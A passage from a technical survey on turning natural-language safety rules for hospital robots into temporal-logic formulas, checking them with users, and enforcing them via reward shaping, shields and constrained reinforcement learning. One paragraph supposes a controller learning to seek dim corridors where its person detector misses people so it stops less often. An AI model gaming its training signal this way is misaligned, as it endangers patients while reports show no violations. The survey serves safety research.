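Suppose someone tells a delivery robot, "Within 10 minutes, go to the pharmacy or go to the laboratory while avoiding the isolation room." The last phrase can apply to the laboratory trip alone or to both trips. In STL, with time in minutes, the readings are

$$F_{[0,10]}\,pharmacy \;\lor\; \big(F_{[0,10]}\,lab \land G_{[0,10]}\,\neg isolation\big)$$

$$F_{[0,10]}(pharmacy \lor lab) \;\land\; G_{[0,10]}\,\neg isolation$$

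Under the first formula, the robot may drive through the isolation room on its way to the pharmacy.

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence of this form to argue that a translator should return every plausible formula. Its system uses a grammatical parser and fixed templates instead of a language model. The parser produces up to 40 analyses of the sentence, and the templates turn each one into a formula. The system then merges the formulas it recognises as equivalent and gives each remaining formula a probability based on the parser's preferences.

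Those probabilities show that the most likely reading can be unsafe. In all five ambiguous sentences that Fushimi and colleagues tested, the formula with the highest probability applied "while avoiding A" to only part of the task. A tool that returned only that formula would have allowed the robot to enter A during the rest of the task. For "reach B and then reach C while avoiding A", with time limits on both trips, the reading that requires avoiding A throughout had a probability of only 1%.

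The researchers also asked ChatGPT to list the readings of the five sentences, and it found 11 of the 14. One of its wrong formulas started the ban on entering A when the robot reached C, but by then the trip was already over. Their own system found all 14, but they had designed its templates for sentences like these, and the whole test had only 12 sentences. The system also can't yet handle rules without explicit times, which would include most of what a nurse might say.

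Aruta and colleagues tested a different ambiguity, in a logic that describes what agents can guarantee whatever the others do. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" can mean that each rover can ensure this alone or that the rovers can ensure it by working together. The difference matters if one rover breaks down, because the others may no longer be able to keep a joint guarantee.

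The prompt told the models to give both formulas for a sentence with two readings, and an answer with only one counted as wrong. On sentences with a single reading, the leading systems scored 85–88%. On the 31 sentences with two readings, GPT-5.4 scored 68%, and the best small model, a version of Qwen-Coder-7B that the researchers had trained for the task, scored 63%. The models often gave only one reading or merged the two. With so few sentences, either figure could be off by about 17 points, but every system did worse on these sentences than on those with a single reading.

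GPT-5.4 is the newest translator in any of these tests. Later models may well be better at finding both readings, which is a separate problem from choosing between them.

### What a better model can and cannot fix

Some errors occur even when the English is clear and a competent logician would get the formula right. The reversed rule for manual override and the late ban on entering A are errors of this kind, which should become rarer as models improve. English and colleagues' results show how quickly this can happen. With correct placeholders and the same prompting method, nl2spec, GPT-3.5-turbo translated 46–51% of sentences correctly, GPT-4o-mini 74–76% and GPT-4.1-mini 88–92%. The leading models of late 2026 probably make few such mistakes in one-sentence rules, though on a ward even a few matter if nobody notices them.

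Missing context is a different problem. The spacecraft engineers knew that "as soon as possible" meant the next time step, and a model with their design documents might have worked that out. Similarly, a model with the ward's floor plan and infection rules could reasonably infer that the robot should never enter the isolation room.

Sometimes, though, the documents don't contain the answer. If a ward manager says that the robot must wait outside a room "when a doctor is with a patient", she may or may not want it to leave once the doctor has gone. Only she can say which, so a more capable model can't work it out either. The model can return a question for her or decline to translate, but any reading it picks on its own is a guess.

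Benchmark scores don't reveal when a model has guessed the meaning of an ambiguous requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa described one of their requirements as ambiguous, yet the models scored 97% on it. The researchers had no record of what its writers meant and accepted any formula that fitted the wording, so the 97% shows only that the formulas were reasonable interpretations.

Language models thus weaken the case for making ward staff write restricted English, but reading it can still be useful. If a model turns the manager's own words into FRETISH and FRET produces the formula, she can check a sentence instead of a line of symbols, and the step from sentence to formula does not depend on the model. This separation is appealing in safety-critical fields, where, according to FRET's developers, rules often discourage or restrict reliance on language models.

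It also has a drawback. A model translating "the robot shall stop promptly" into FRETISH has to choose a number or accept the default timing, and it can make up "within 2 ticks" as easily as the engineer at Scania made up a time limit. The resulting sentence looks exact, and a reader can't tell from it that the number came from the model rather than the manager.

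## Ways to check a formula against what its author meant

A ward manager who can't read logic still has to find out whether a formula matches the rule she has in mind. A tool can translate the formula back into English, draw it, let her try it on example runs, or ask her about runs that some candidate formulas allow and others forbid. Another approach allows for some wrong formulas and limits how often a robot acts on one. In most tests of these methods, a computer simulated the user. The one controlled experiment with people had encouraging results, but all of its participants could program.

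### Putting the formula back into English

The simplest check is to translate the formula back into controlled English and ask the author whether that is what she meant. If she wrote "when a person comes near, the robot shall stop" and the translation is "whenever a person is near, the robot eventually stops", she can see from the word "eventually" that the formula contains a default she never chose.

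Reading an English explanation of a formula works as a check only if fixed rules produce the explanation from the formula. A language model that mistranslated the author's request might describe its formula in the words of the request, and the description would look right. FRET avoids this problem because, according to Giannakopoulou and colleagues, it stores its English explanations in advance, as it does its formulas.

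A restatement is better at revealing errors in a formula than omissions. The author can notice the words "eventually stops", but she may not realize that the robot may drive off again a moment later, because the sentence doesn't mention it. People also overlook visible errors, as most of the practitioners at Volvo apparently did with the unsupported "or".

### Diagrams and simulation

FRET's diagrams show when a requirement applies. In an example from Giannakopoulou and colleagues, an autopilot must be engaged, with no other lateral mode active, whenever the aircraft is in roll-hold mode. A grey box marks the time in that mode, and a green band across the whole box shows that the required response must hold throughout. An author who wanted the autopilot engaged only at the start of the mode could see that the band is too long.

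FRET's simulator draws each variable as a line that is high when the variable is true and low when it is false. As the user changes these lines, a model checker (a program that tests formulas against a system's possible behaviour) uses the formula to check whether the requirement holds. The result therefore doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of the formula.

A ward manager could use the simulator to discover that the "upon" rule lets the arm move again beside a person. But she would have to think of trying such a run, and many people in the capture-the-flag experiment probably failed at that step. The evidence for the diagrams and the simulator is also informal. It consists of the FRET team's experience with developers on a NASA mission and includes no comparison between users with and without these aids.

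### Asking about a run on which two formulas disagree

A computer can find the revealing run instead. Given two candidate formulas $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, a model checker looks for a trace that satisfies

$$(\varphi_1 \land \neg\varphi_2) \lor (\neg\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2)$$

If a trace satisfies exactly one of two candidate formulas, the author can choose between them by accepting or rejecting the trace, without seeing either formula. For example, one run in which the arm stops once beside a person who stays for several ticks is enough to distinguish the "upon" and "whenever" readings. The approval bias that Siu and colleagues found could still do harm here. Accepting a run eliminates the formula that forbids it, so an author who accepts too readily will end up with a rule that is too permissive.

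Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, built LTLTalk, a tool for instructing a simulated robot that collects coloured shapes. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7, 4)", and steers the robot through one example. In the paper's example, this leaves four candidate meanings: take one red item, take one item of any colour, take every red item, or cross a wet tile before taking the red items.

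LTLTalk first shows the user the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which eliminates the candidate that allows any colour. LTLTalk then shows the robot staying on dry tiles and taking one of two red items. The user accepts this, which eliminates two more candidates and leaves the intended one.

The researchers ran ten such commands five times each and checked the results against formulas they had chosen in advance. LTLTalk found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions. Without the questions, its first guess would have been right in only 15. In ten of the 12 failures, the intended formula was longer than the tool's limit, so LTLTalk could not have found it whatever the answers were. For a command to fetch an item from each of two places, LTLTalk settled on a formula that also fixed the order of the visits, even with a higher limit.

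LTLTalk can learn only tasks that a robot can finish, such as "reach the dock, and stay dry on the way", where the prohibition ends at the dock. It can't learn "never enter the isolation room", because no finite run can fulfil that rule.

### Shorter traces and fewer questions

When a language model proposes hundreds of formulas, choosing among them can take too many questions. If each answer eliminates only one candidate, *n* candidates can take *n* − 1 questions. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of questions by using "low-complexity distinguishing traces". In its tool, ARTEMIS, a language model translates the requirement into a controlled language such as FRETISH, one part at a time, and proposes several versions of each part.

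One ARTEMIS example is a Lockheed Martin requirement that exceeding sensor limits shall "latch an autopilot pullup". The model proposes "upon" and "whenever" for the trigger, and nine timings for the pull-up, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually". The user first confirms that the parts preserve everything in the original sentence, then judges short traces for one part at a time. The traces for the pull-up show only whether it is on at each step. ARTEMIS chooses traces that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so either answer eliminates roughly half. Three answers are enough to pick one of the nine timings, while the older method could need eight.

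Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five collections. They counted a translation as successful if at least one of ten attempts matched a reading that experts considered plausible. The experts listed as many as 64 plausible readings for a single lung ventilator requirement. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. One of the competing methods had the model choose from the same templates written as logic, so the English-like form seems to help. These results are much better evidence for translating through FRETISH than the *InterTrans* figures are. The test favours ARTEMIS somewhat, though, because every requirement had at least one plausible reading that the controlled language could express.

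ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 answers for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93 with the same candidates. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.5 times fewer answers on average than LTLTalk. Its traces were about three steps long and had about three variables.

These counts apply only when a correct formula is on the list. For 14% of the requirements, the model produced no plausible formula in up to 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added the experts' formulas before counting the questions. In real use, nobody could add the right formula, and the author might answer every question correctly but end up with a wrong formula that fit her answers.

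The users were also simulated by a program that accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, without error. A person would make mistakes, and one mistake can permanently eliminate the intended formula. If she judged each trace correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, she would have only a 57% chance of judging all 11 traces correctly.

### Learning the formula from answers

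Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, don't need a language model to propose candidates. Their method, published in November 2026, starts with every formula up to a certain length, which can mean millions of them. It uses a version of LTL for finite traces and works like this:

1. The user labels a few starting runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
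2. The program keeps every formula that agrees with the labels and takes one of the shortest as its working guess.
3. It compares the guess with a rival formula and looks for a run on which they disagree.
4. The user labels that run. The program discards all the formulas that conflict with the label, which always include either the guess or the rival. If the guess was wrong, the rival replaces it.
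5. If no run separates the two, they have the same meaning, and the program discards the rival without asking anything.
6. The program stops when no remaining formula can be told apart from the guess.

In the paper's example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the program guesses a formula that requires only a delivery at some time after each pickup. It shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, which eliminates that formula and every other formula that allows it.

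The user can also give hints in ordinary language by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions such as "Is something required missing?" or "Do any events happen in the wrong order?" After a "yes", the user answers a second question about the details. In the example, the user hints that a pickup must lead to a delivery, which reduces the number of labels the program needs from 20 to 16.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with five trials for each. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found the right meaning in all 180 trials. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when runs could contain any sequence of events, and 12.5 when runs had to be possible in a simulated setting, such as an office or a taxi's route. Both averages include the labels for the starting runs, of which there were usually ten. Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to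 16%. Wrong hints did no harm if the program used them only to decide which rivals to compare first. If it used them to rule formulas out, a wrong hint reduced the success rate to between 54% and 74%.

Watching a robot at work can fail to reveal that a rule is wrong. A faster version of the program compared its guess with only three rivals before stopping, and it ended with a wrong formula 135 times in the simulated settings. When the researchers tested those formulas on random runs, 60 runs per formula exposed three of the 135, and 300 runs exposed 21. The undetected formulas gave the wrong verdict on at most 0.2% of runs. Staff on a ward could watch their robot for weeks without seeing one of those runs, whereas the full method looks for them deliberately.

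The labels in these tests also came from a program that knew the target formula, and Roy and Huang leave a study with people to future work. The formulas were short, with at most seven symbols as the researchers count them. FRET's "upon" formula for the ward arm has 14 by the same count, even if "within 2 ticks" counts as one symbol. With the limit raised to only nine symbols, one run involved 31 million formulas and took more than a minute of computing.

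### What happened when people answered

The best evidence that people can check a formula this way comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026). Its tool, PICK, typically starts with about four candidate formulas. It shows the user two examples at a time, and she accepts each one, rejects it or marks it "unsure". PICK drops a candidate after two answers against it. If it drops them all, the user learns that none of the formulas fits, or that her answers conflict.

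Prasad and colleagues recruited people with programming experience online, 50 for each group. One experiment used regular expressions, formulas that describe patterns in text, such as a valid date. A control group picked an expression from a list of candidates. Two other groups judged examples with PICK, one with the list visible and one with it hidden. The table shows how many in each group ended with the right answer.

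| Task | Picked from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging examples clearly helped with the strings and the dates. For times, the improvement was statistically significant only when the list was hidden, and for variable names it wasn't significant. Hiding the list made no significant difference to people who judged examples, which is encouraging for authors who can't read the formulas.

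The task about dates is the most relevant to safety because every candidate was wrong. Only about a quarter of the people who read the list of candidates rejected them all, compared with about two-thirds of those who judged examples. A ward manager would be in the same position if a language model had misunderstood her rule in every version it produced.

In the pilot rounds, a single answer against a candidate initially eliminated it, and many participants ended up with no candidates. Raising the threshold to two answers made this much less common. Simulations that assume perfect answers therefore probably underestimate how many questions real users need.

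Prasad and colleagues ran similar experiments on access-control policies, where PICK also improved accuracy, and on LTL, where novices using it matched people with training in the field. The researchers screened out anyone without programming experience or some familiarity with Boolean logic, so these novices weren't lay people in the sense that ward staff are. The participants also compared examples with a description the researchers had written. A ward manager would compare them with her own intention, which might be easier if she knows what she wants, or harder if she hasn't decided.

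None of these studies tested lay people on rules of their own. Still, PICK's results make distinguishing examples the most promising of these methods for lay authors, who need no knowledge of logic to judge whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable. A project that uses the method should let authors change their answers and require more than one answer before discarding a formula.

Some commercial software already asks users questions of this kind. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a coding tool that translates requirements into logic the user doesn't see, uses a solver to find ambiguities, contradictions and gaps, and presents each one as a question with two possible answers. The user can also let a language model choose the answer, which saves time but means that nobody who knows the intended meaning has confirmed it.

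### Limiting the risk without asking the author

All these methods take up the author's time for each rule. Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, present a method that asks her nothing about an individual request. It tries to limit how often the system issues a controller that breaks the intended rule. NL2RCtrl, also from November 2026, handles a request in four steps:

1. A language model translates the request ten times. The system discards any formula that is ungrammatical or impossible to satisfy.
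2. The system groups formulas that are true of exactly the same traces, and ranks the groups by size.
3. It takes one formula from each of the *k* largest groups and joins them with "and".
4. It tries to build a controller that provably satisfies the combined formula in a mathematical model of the machine. If it can't, it abstains, meaning that it issues no controller.

Suppose six of ten translations of a ward rule are $G(near \to F\,still)$, three are $G(near \to still)$ and one is something else. The most common formula alone would let the robot stop an hour late. With *k* = 2, the robot has to satisfy the two most common formulas, so it must be still whenever a person is near, which is safe under either reading. But if all ten translations leave out the same requirement, such as keeping the drug cabinet locked unless someone gives a code, the combination will usually leave it out too.

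A larger *k* is more cautious but makes it more likely that no controller can satisfy the combination. To choose *k*, the system uses a statistical method called conformal risk control. It needs a set of *n* calibration cases, each consisting of a request and a formula known to be what its author intended. A case counts as a loss if the system would issue a controller although the combined formula doesn't guarantee the intended one. Abstaining never counts as a loss. If $L(k)$ is the number of losses and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable risk, the system picks the smallest *k* for which

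$$\frac{L(k)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 calibration cases and a risk limit of 10%, the condition becomes $(L(k)+1)/100 \le 0.10$, so at most nine losses are allowed. If there were 20 losses with *k* = 1, 12 with *k* = 2 and eight with *k* = 3, the system would use *k* = 3. If no value of *k* reduced the losses to nine or fewer, it would abstain on every request. The added 1 counts the next request, whose outcome is still unknown, as a loss. For the same reason, 99 cases can't support a limit below 1%, even with no losses.

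Bayat and Jungers tested the method on a simulated vehicle that drives between coloured regions. They had requests for 1,126 different formulas, and used 300 of the formulas for calibration and 826 for testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the translations.

| Method | Risk limit | Controller issued from a formula that didn't guarantee the intended one | Controller issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no calibration | None | 22.7% | 88.5% |
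| NL2RCtrl | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NL2RCtrl | 15% | 13.5% | 84.6% |
| NL2RCtrl | 20% | 16.4% | 86.3% |
| NL2RCtrl | 25% | 22.9% | 89.5% |

At a limit of 15%, the method removed about two-fifths of the risk while issuing only slightly fewer controllers. At a limit of 10%, it abstained on every request. Even when it combined every group of translations, the result was satisfiable and guaranteed the intended formula for only 82% of the requests.

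The limit applies to the error rate over all requests, including those on which the system abstains. The error rate among the controllers it issues is higher, and that is the rate that matters to someone who receives one. At the 15% limit, about 16% of the controllers issued came from a formula that didn't guarantee the intended one. Some of those controllers may have behaved correctly anyway, but a hospital would find even a much lower figure hard to accept. The most important safety rule in the experiment didn't depend on translation, because the researchers added "never hit an obstacle" to every formula themselves.

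The guarantee depends on knowing the intended formulas for the calibration cases. On a ward, somebody would first have to establish what 99 rules were meant to say, perhaps by asking the people who wrote them about distinguishing traces. Even in the experiment, the researchers manually reviewed only a subset of the benchmark's translations.

The second assumption is that future requests and the calibration cases are like random draws from the same pool. A new ward, a manager who phrases things differently or a rule about an unfamiliar hazard could break this assumption, and the method would not detect it.

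The guarantee also depends on building each controller with a proof that it satisfies the combined formula. A reinforcement-learning controller that learns from penalties has no such proof, so it could break the rule even if the formula were exactly right.

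## Experiments that train controllers from stated constraints

A formula has no effect on a robot until training or run-time software uses it, even if it means exactly what a ward manager intended. Engineers can turn the formula into a reward, use a ranking of several requirements to shape the reward, or build a shield that blocks actions while the robot is running. Some researchers skip the formula and train the controller on English text. In their experiments, almost all of them in simulation, the share of runs in which controllers broke a constraint they were supposed to obey ranged from zero to more than half. Most of these tests also assume error-free signals, although no hospital has them.

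### Turning a formula into an automaton

Suppose a delivery robot must visit the pharmacy, then the ward, and never enter the isolation room:

$$F(pharmacy \land F\,ward) \land G\,\neg isolation$$

Outside the ward, the robot's sensors may show the same scene whether or not it has been to the pharmacy, so it can't choose the right action from them alone. An automaton, a small diagram of states and the moves between them, keeps track of whether the robot has been there.

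| Automaton state | What has happened | What changes it | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Reaching the pharmacy leads to "collected" | 0 |
| Collected | The robot has been to the pharmacy | Reaching the ward leads to "delivered" | 0 |
| Delivered | The robot has then been to the ward | Nothing, if it stays out of the isolation room | 1 |
| Failed | The robot has entered the isolation room | Nothing | 0 |

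Entering the isolation room moves the automaton from any other state to "failed". "Delivered" is an accepting state. An endless run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state infinitely often.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) describes the usual way of training with such automata:

1. At the start of each training run, the software picks a random formula and builds its automaton.
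2. At every step, it works out which propositions are true and updates the automaton's state.
3. The policy receives this state together with its ordinary observations and chooses an action.
4. Accepting states earn reward, so the best policy visits them as often as possible.

After training on many formulas, the policy can attempt one it has never met.

The construction guarantees only that the automaton tracks the formula correctly. The reward encourages compliance but can favour a risky policy even when a safe one exists. Reinforcement learning usually discounts a reward $t$ steps ahead by multiplying it by $\gamma^t$. Suppose the robot can deliver in 20 steps by a route with a 5% chance of straying into the isolation room, or in 30 steps by a route with no such risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short route has a value of $0.95 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.78$ and the long one $0.99^{30} \approx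 0.74$, so the best policy takes the short route. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 0.93 and 0.97, and the best policy takes the long route. A ward manager would never see $\gamma$, and her formula does not determine it.

### How well trained policies obey new formulas

The best recent comparison is *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), which tests five methods on a grid of letters, on simulated robots moving among coloured zones, and on a simulated arm. A typical task is to reach a blue or magenta zone and then a yellow one, without entering a green one along the way. The table gives results for the coloured zones. Familiar formulas resemble those used in training. Endless tasks have no final goal; for example, the robot must visit two zones repeatedly and never enter two others.

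| Method | Success, familiar formulas | Success, unseen formulas | Violations, familiar | Violations, unseen | Violations, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 21% | 40% | Not reported |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 9% | 11% | 23–46% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 6% | 15% | Not reported |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 9% | 13% | 17–34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% | 1% | 4–5% |

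*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduced GenZ-LTL, which, unlike the other methods, shows the policy only the current subgoal, such as "reach the pharmacy and avoid the isolation room". This breaks a long unfamiliar formula into short familiar pieces. GenZ-LTL also differs in treating avoidance as a hard constraint in training. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to decide when an action is too risky, and Guo and colleagues found that a suitable threshold may vary from formula to formula.

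Guo and colleagues were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but GenZ-LTL's lead is large and appears in all three environments. But breaking a constraint in one of every 20 or 25 endless runs would be far too often for a robot working near patients. GenZ-LTL also succeeded less often as the number of regions to avoid grew. When several robots shared a space, it broke the constraints in 6–8% of endless runs, and that test ignored collisions between the robots.

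### Shaping the reward from ranked requirements

A robot that earns reward only on arrival may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Reward shaping gives it feedback at every step. In Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, the engineer writes each requirement with one of four keywords, which amount to a tiny controlled language:

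- "Ensure" is for safety: the condition must always hold.
- "Achieve" and "conquer" are for the target: the robot must reach it once, or reach it and stay.
- "Encourage" is for comfort: the condition should hold as often as possible. Every run satisfies such a requirement, even if the condition never holds.

Safety outranks the target, which outranks comfort. In the driving task, for example, the car must never hit a wall, should complete a lap, and should preferably steer gently. Each requirement gets a score $r$ between 0 and 1 in every state, and safety requirements can score only 0 or 1. With one requirement of each kind, the scores combine into a potential:

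$$\Psi = r_{safety} + r_{safety}\,r_{target} + r_{safety}\,r_{target}\,r_{comfort}$$

At each step, the robot receives its basic reward plus the change in $\Psi$. Suppose it is safe, halfway to its target and fully comfortable, so $\Psi = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$. Becoming uncomfortable would reduce $\Psi$ by 0.5, while becoming unsafe would reduce it to 0.

Berducci and colleagues prove that a policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best under the basic one. The basic reward is 1 for being at the target and 0 otherwise, and a safety violation merely ends the run. It therefore favours a robot that delivers in 95 runs out of 100 and hits somebody in the other five over one that delivers in 94 and stops safely in the other six. The ranking guides learning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that safety comes first.

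The theorem also assumes no discounting, but the experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$. The table compares the ranked method with TLTL, an earlier method that scores the whole task as a single formula. The researchers tested each trained policy in 50 random runs.

| Task | Ranked: safe | Ranked: safe and reached target | Single formula: safe | Single formula: safe and reached target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
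| Driving a lap | 97% | 73% | 38% | 32% |
| Following a car | 100% | 99% | 94% | 12% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91% | 91% | 92% | 0% |
| Walking on two legs | 96% | 96% | 96% | 45% |
| Walking past obstacles | 85% | 85% | 98% | 0% |

The ranked method was much better at completing the tasks, but it still broke a safety requirement in 9% of runs on one of the five tasks and 15% on another. The researchers also ran their driving policies on small model race cars as a demonstration, but reported no violation rates for those runs.

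*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same shaping for target and comfort but keeps safety out of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process has a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, and the policy must maximise reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a limit of 0.1 collisions per run would allow a robot to hit people ten times in one run and never in the next 99. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed writing such constraints in formal languages.

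### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a component that monitors the situation and stops the policy from taking actions that would break a formal constraint. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent with a shield can keep learning and stay safe while it explores. Unlike a penalty, a shield works before the network has learned that an action is bad.

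Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give a precise version. For each action, the shield works out the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, supposing that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action only if this probability is at most $\lambda$. The researchers prove that, over $m$ steps, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most

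$$1 - (1-\lambda)^m$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the bound for 500 steps is 39%, and with $\lambda = 0.0001$ it is 5%. The true risk may be much lower, but a limit that looks strict for one step can give only a weak guarantee over a long run.

The proof assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, that its state is known exactly, and that it never reaches a state where the shield permits no action. On a ward, a robot with no permitted action would have to hand over to a person. Some older shields avoid this problem by judging each action against the safest one available, so at least one action is always permitted. Scarbro and colleagues note that this gives no overall guarantee, because even the safest available action may be dangerous.

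Someone must also supply a model of how the environment responds to each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a practical barrier, along with a shortage of software, and reports only one known tool that builds shields for environments with chance events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses samples to estimate a range of plausible probabilities for each transition, then guards against the worst case. The safety condition is an LTL formula that must hold with at least a chosen probability. The shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case, and with high confidence those policies are also safe in the real environment. This is the strongest guarantee among the methods here, and the method uses formulas like those that FRET produces.

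Some software also called a shield makes unsafe actions less likely without blocking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes probabilistic logic shields, in which a neural network can supply the probability that a fact such as "a person is near" is true. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of taking each action by the probability that the action is safe. Suppose a policy would drive on with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1, and the shield computes a 30% chance that driving on is safe and a 100% chance that stopping is. The weights become 0.27 and 0.10, so the robot still drives on 73% of the time.

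### Constraints given as free text

Some users might prefer to write a constraint as an ordinary sentence and let the controller learn what it means. In *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020) trained a checker to recognise when a run had broken a written constraint, and turned violations into negative rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) then built HazardWorld, a benchmark for controllers that receive their constraints as free text.

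In the grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a 13-by-13 map with lava, water and grass. It sees only the 7-by-7 area around it. In the robot version, a simulated robot drives to a goal among obstacles, some of which move. The constraints limit how often the agent may enter a type of terrain, require it to keep a minimum distance from something, or forbid an action once some other event has happened, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

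Crowd workers wrote the 984 texts for the grid and the 2,381 for the robot. They are the closest to lay authors in any experiment on trained controllers described here. But the researchers told each worker which constraint to describe, including the hazard and the number or distance, and later removed invalid texts. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often lay people write the wrong rule.

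Yang and colleagues split their agent into two networks. An interpreter takes the text and the agent's surroundings as input, marks the forbidden squares and predicts how many visits the text allows. A policy network then uses these results to choose an action. The researchers first trained the interpreter on labelled runs of an agent that moved at random, then trained the policy with penalties based on the interpreter's output. In the main test, the agent had to follow unseen texts on new maps with a changed reward. The key, previously the most valuable object, now carried a three-point penalty.

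The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations, but Yang and colleagues say the benchmark remains far from solved. In a separate test, they gave the policy the true forbidden squares and the true limit instead of the interpreter's predictions, and violations beyond the limit fell close to zero. In this simple grid, following a constraint seems easier than working out what the text means.

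Later methods use pretrained language models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 to condense the constraint, then a smaller model to turn the condensed text and a description of the current situation into lists of numbers. The software reports a violation if the two lists are similar enough. On one grid layout, this caught 98.0% of violations, compared with 86.6% before the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model. On a harder layout with only one safe path through lava, the trained agent committed 3.2 violations per run with the condensing stage and 6.8 without it.

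Condensing helps because the original texts are wordy and vague, but the meaning then depends on GPT-3.5's interpretation, which the author never confirms. Similarity is also a strange test of compliance. It suits rules that name what they forbid, since "Don't touch lava" resembles "the agent is on lava". But a rule such as "stay on the path" would resemble a description of an agent obeying it, unless the condensing stage first turned it into a prohibition.

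The method in *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the text with the whole run so far, which suits rules about order and number. It also spreads the penalty for a violation over the earlier steps that led to it. In the grid, an agent trained this way broke its constraint in 28% of runs, compared with 61% for an agent trained with hand-written violation checks and 88% for one that ignored constraints. In a robot task, the best versions of the method reduced the violation rate to 10–11%.

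The learned guess at the constraint worked better than the exact check because the exact check penalised the agent only at the moment of violation, which gave it little information about which earlier step had been the mistake. A requirement stated as an exact formula can be a poor training signal for the same reason. The texts in this experiment came from templates, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would handle a nurse's own wording. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a similar translation of rules into costs for language-model agents.

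### When the formula is right but the signals are wrong

Guo and colleagues' simulator provides the true value of every proposition, but on a ward, the value of *near* comes from a detector. Suppose a robot with the rule $G(near \to still)$ encounters people 500 times, and its policy always stops it when the detector sets *near* to true. In 2% of the encounters, the detector misses the person throughout.

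| | Encounters | *near* in the record | Robot | Recorded trace | The person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detected | 490 | True | Stops | Satisfies the formula | Protected |
| Person missed | 10 | False | May drive on | Satisfies the formula | Unprotected |

About ten people go unprotected, yet a monitor that checks the formula against the record reports no violations. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 500 people are protected is $0.98^{500}$, about 1 in 24,000. If *person* means that a person is actually present, the ward's intended requirement was $G(person \to still)$. The robot's formula guarantees this only if $G(person \to near)$ also holds, which is a claim about the detector.

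Training could make the misses more frequent. If the penalties depend on the detector's output, the controller receives no penalty for driving past somebody the detector misses. It may then learn to choose a dim corridor where the detector works badly, because it has to stop less often there. A 2% miss rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the trained robot's miss rate. Basing the penalties on people's true positions, which a simulator can provide, would remove this incentive.

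Scarbro and colleagues designed their shield for unreliable perception. The perception network outputs a set of possible states rather than a single estimate, and the set is large when the image is unclear. The method uses calibration images to adjust the sets so that they contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield permits an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set. If the set includes both "person" and "no person", the robot must stop. In a case study of an aircraft that taxis by camera, the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

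However, the 99% is an average over all images. If people appear in only 1% of the images, a detector that misses all of those people can still reach 99%. A hospital would need a separate figure for images with people in them, and probably for people on the floor or in wheelchairs. The calibration images must also resemble those the robot will encounter in use.

### Complying by doing too little

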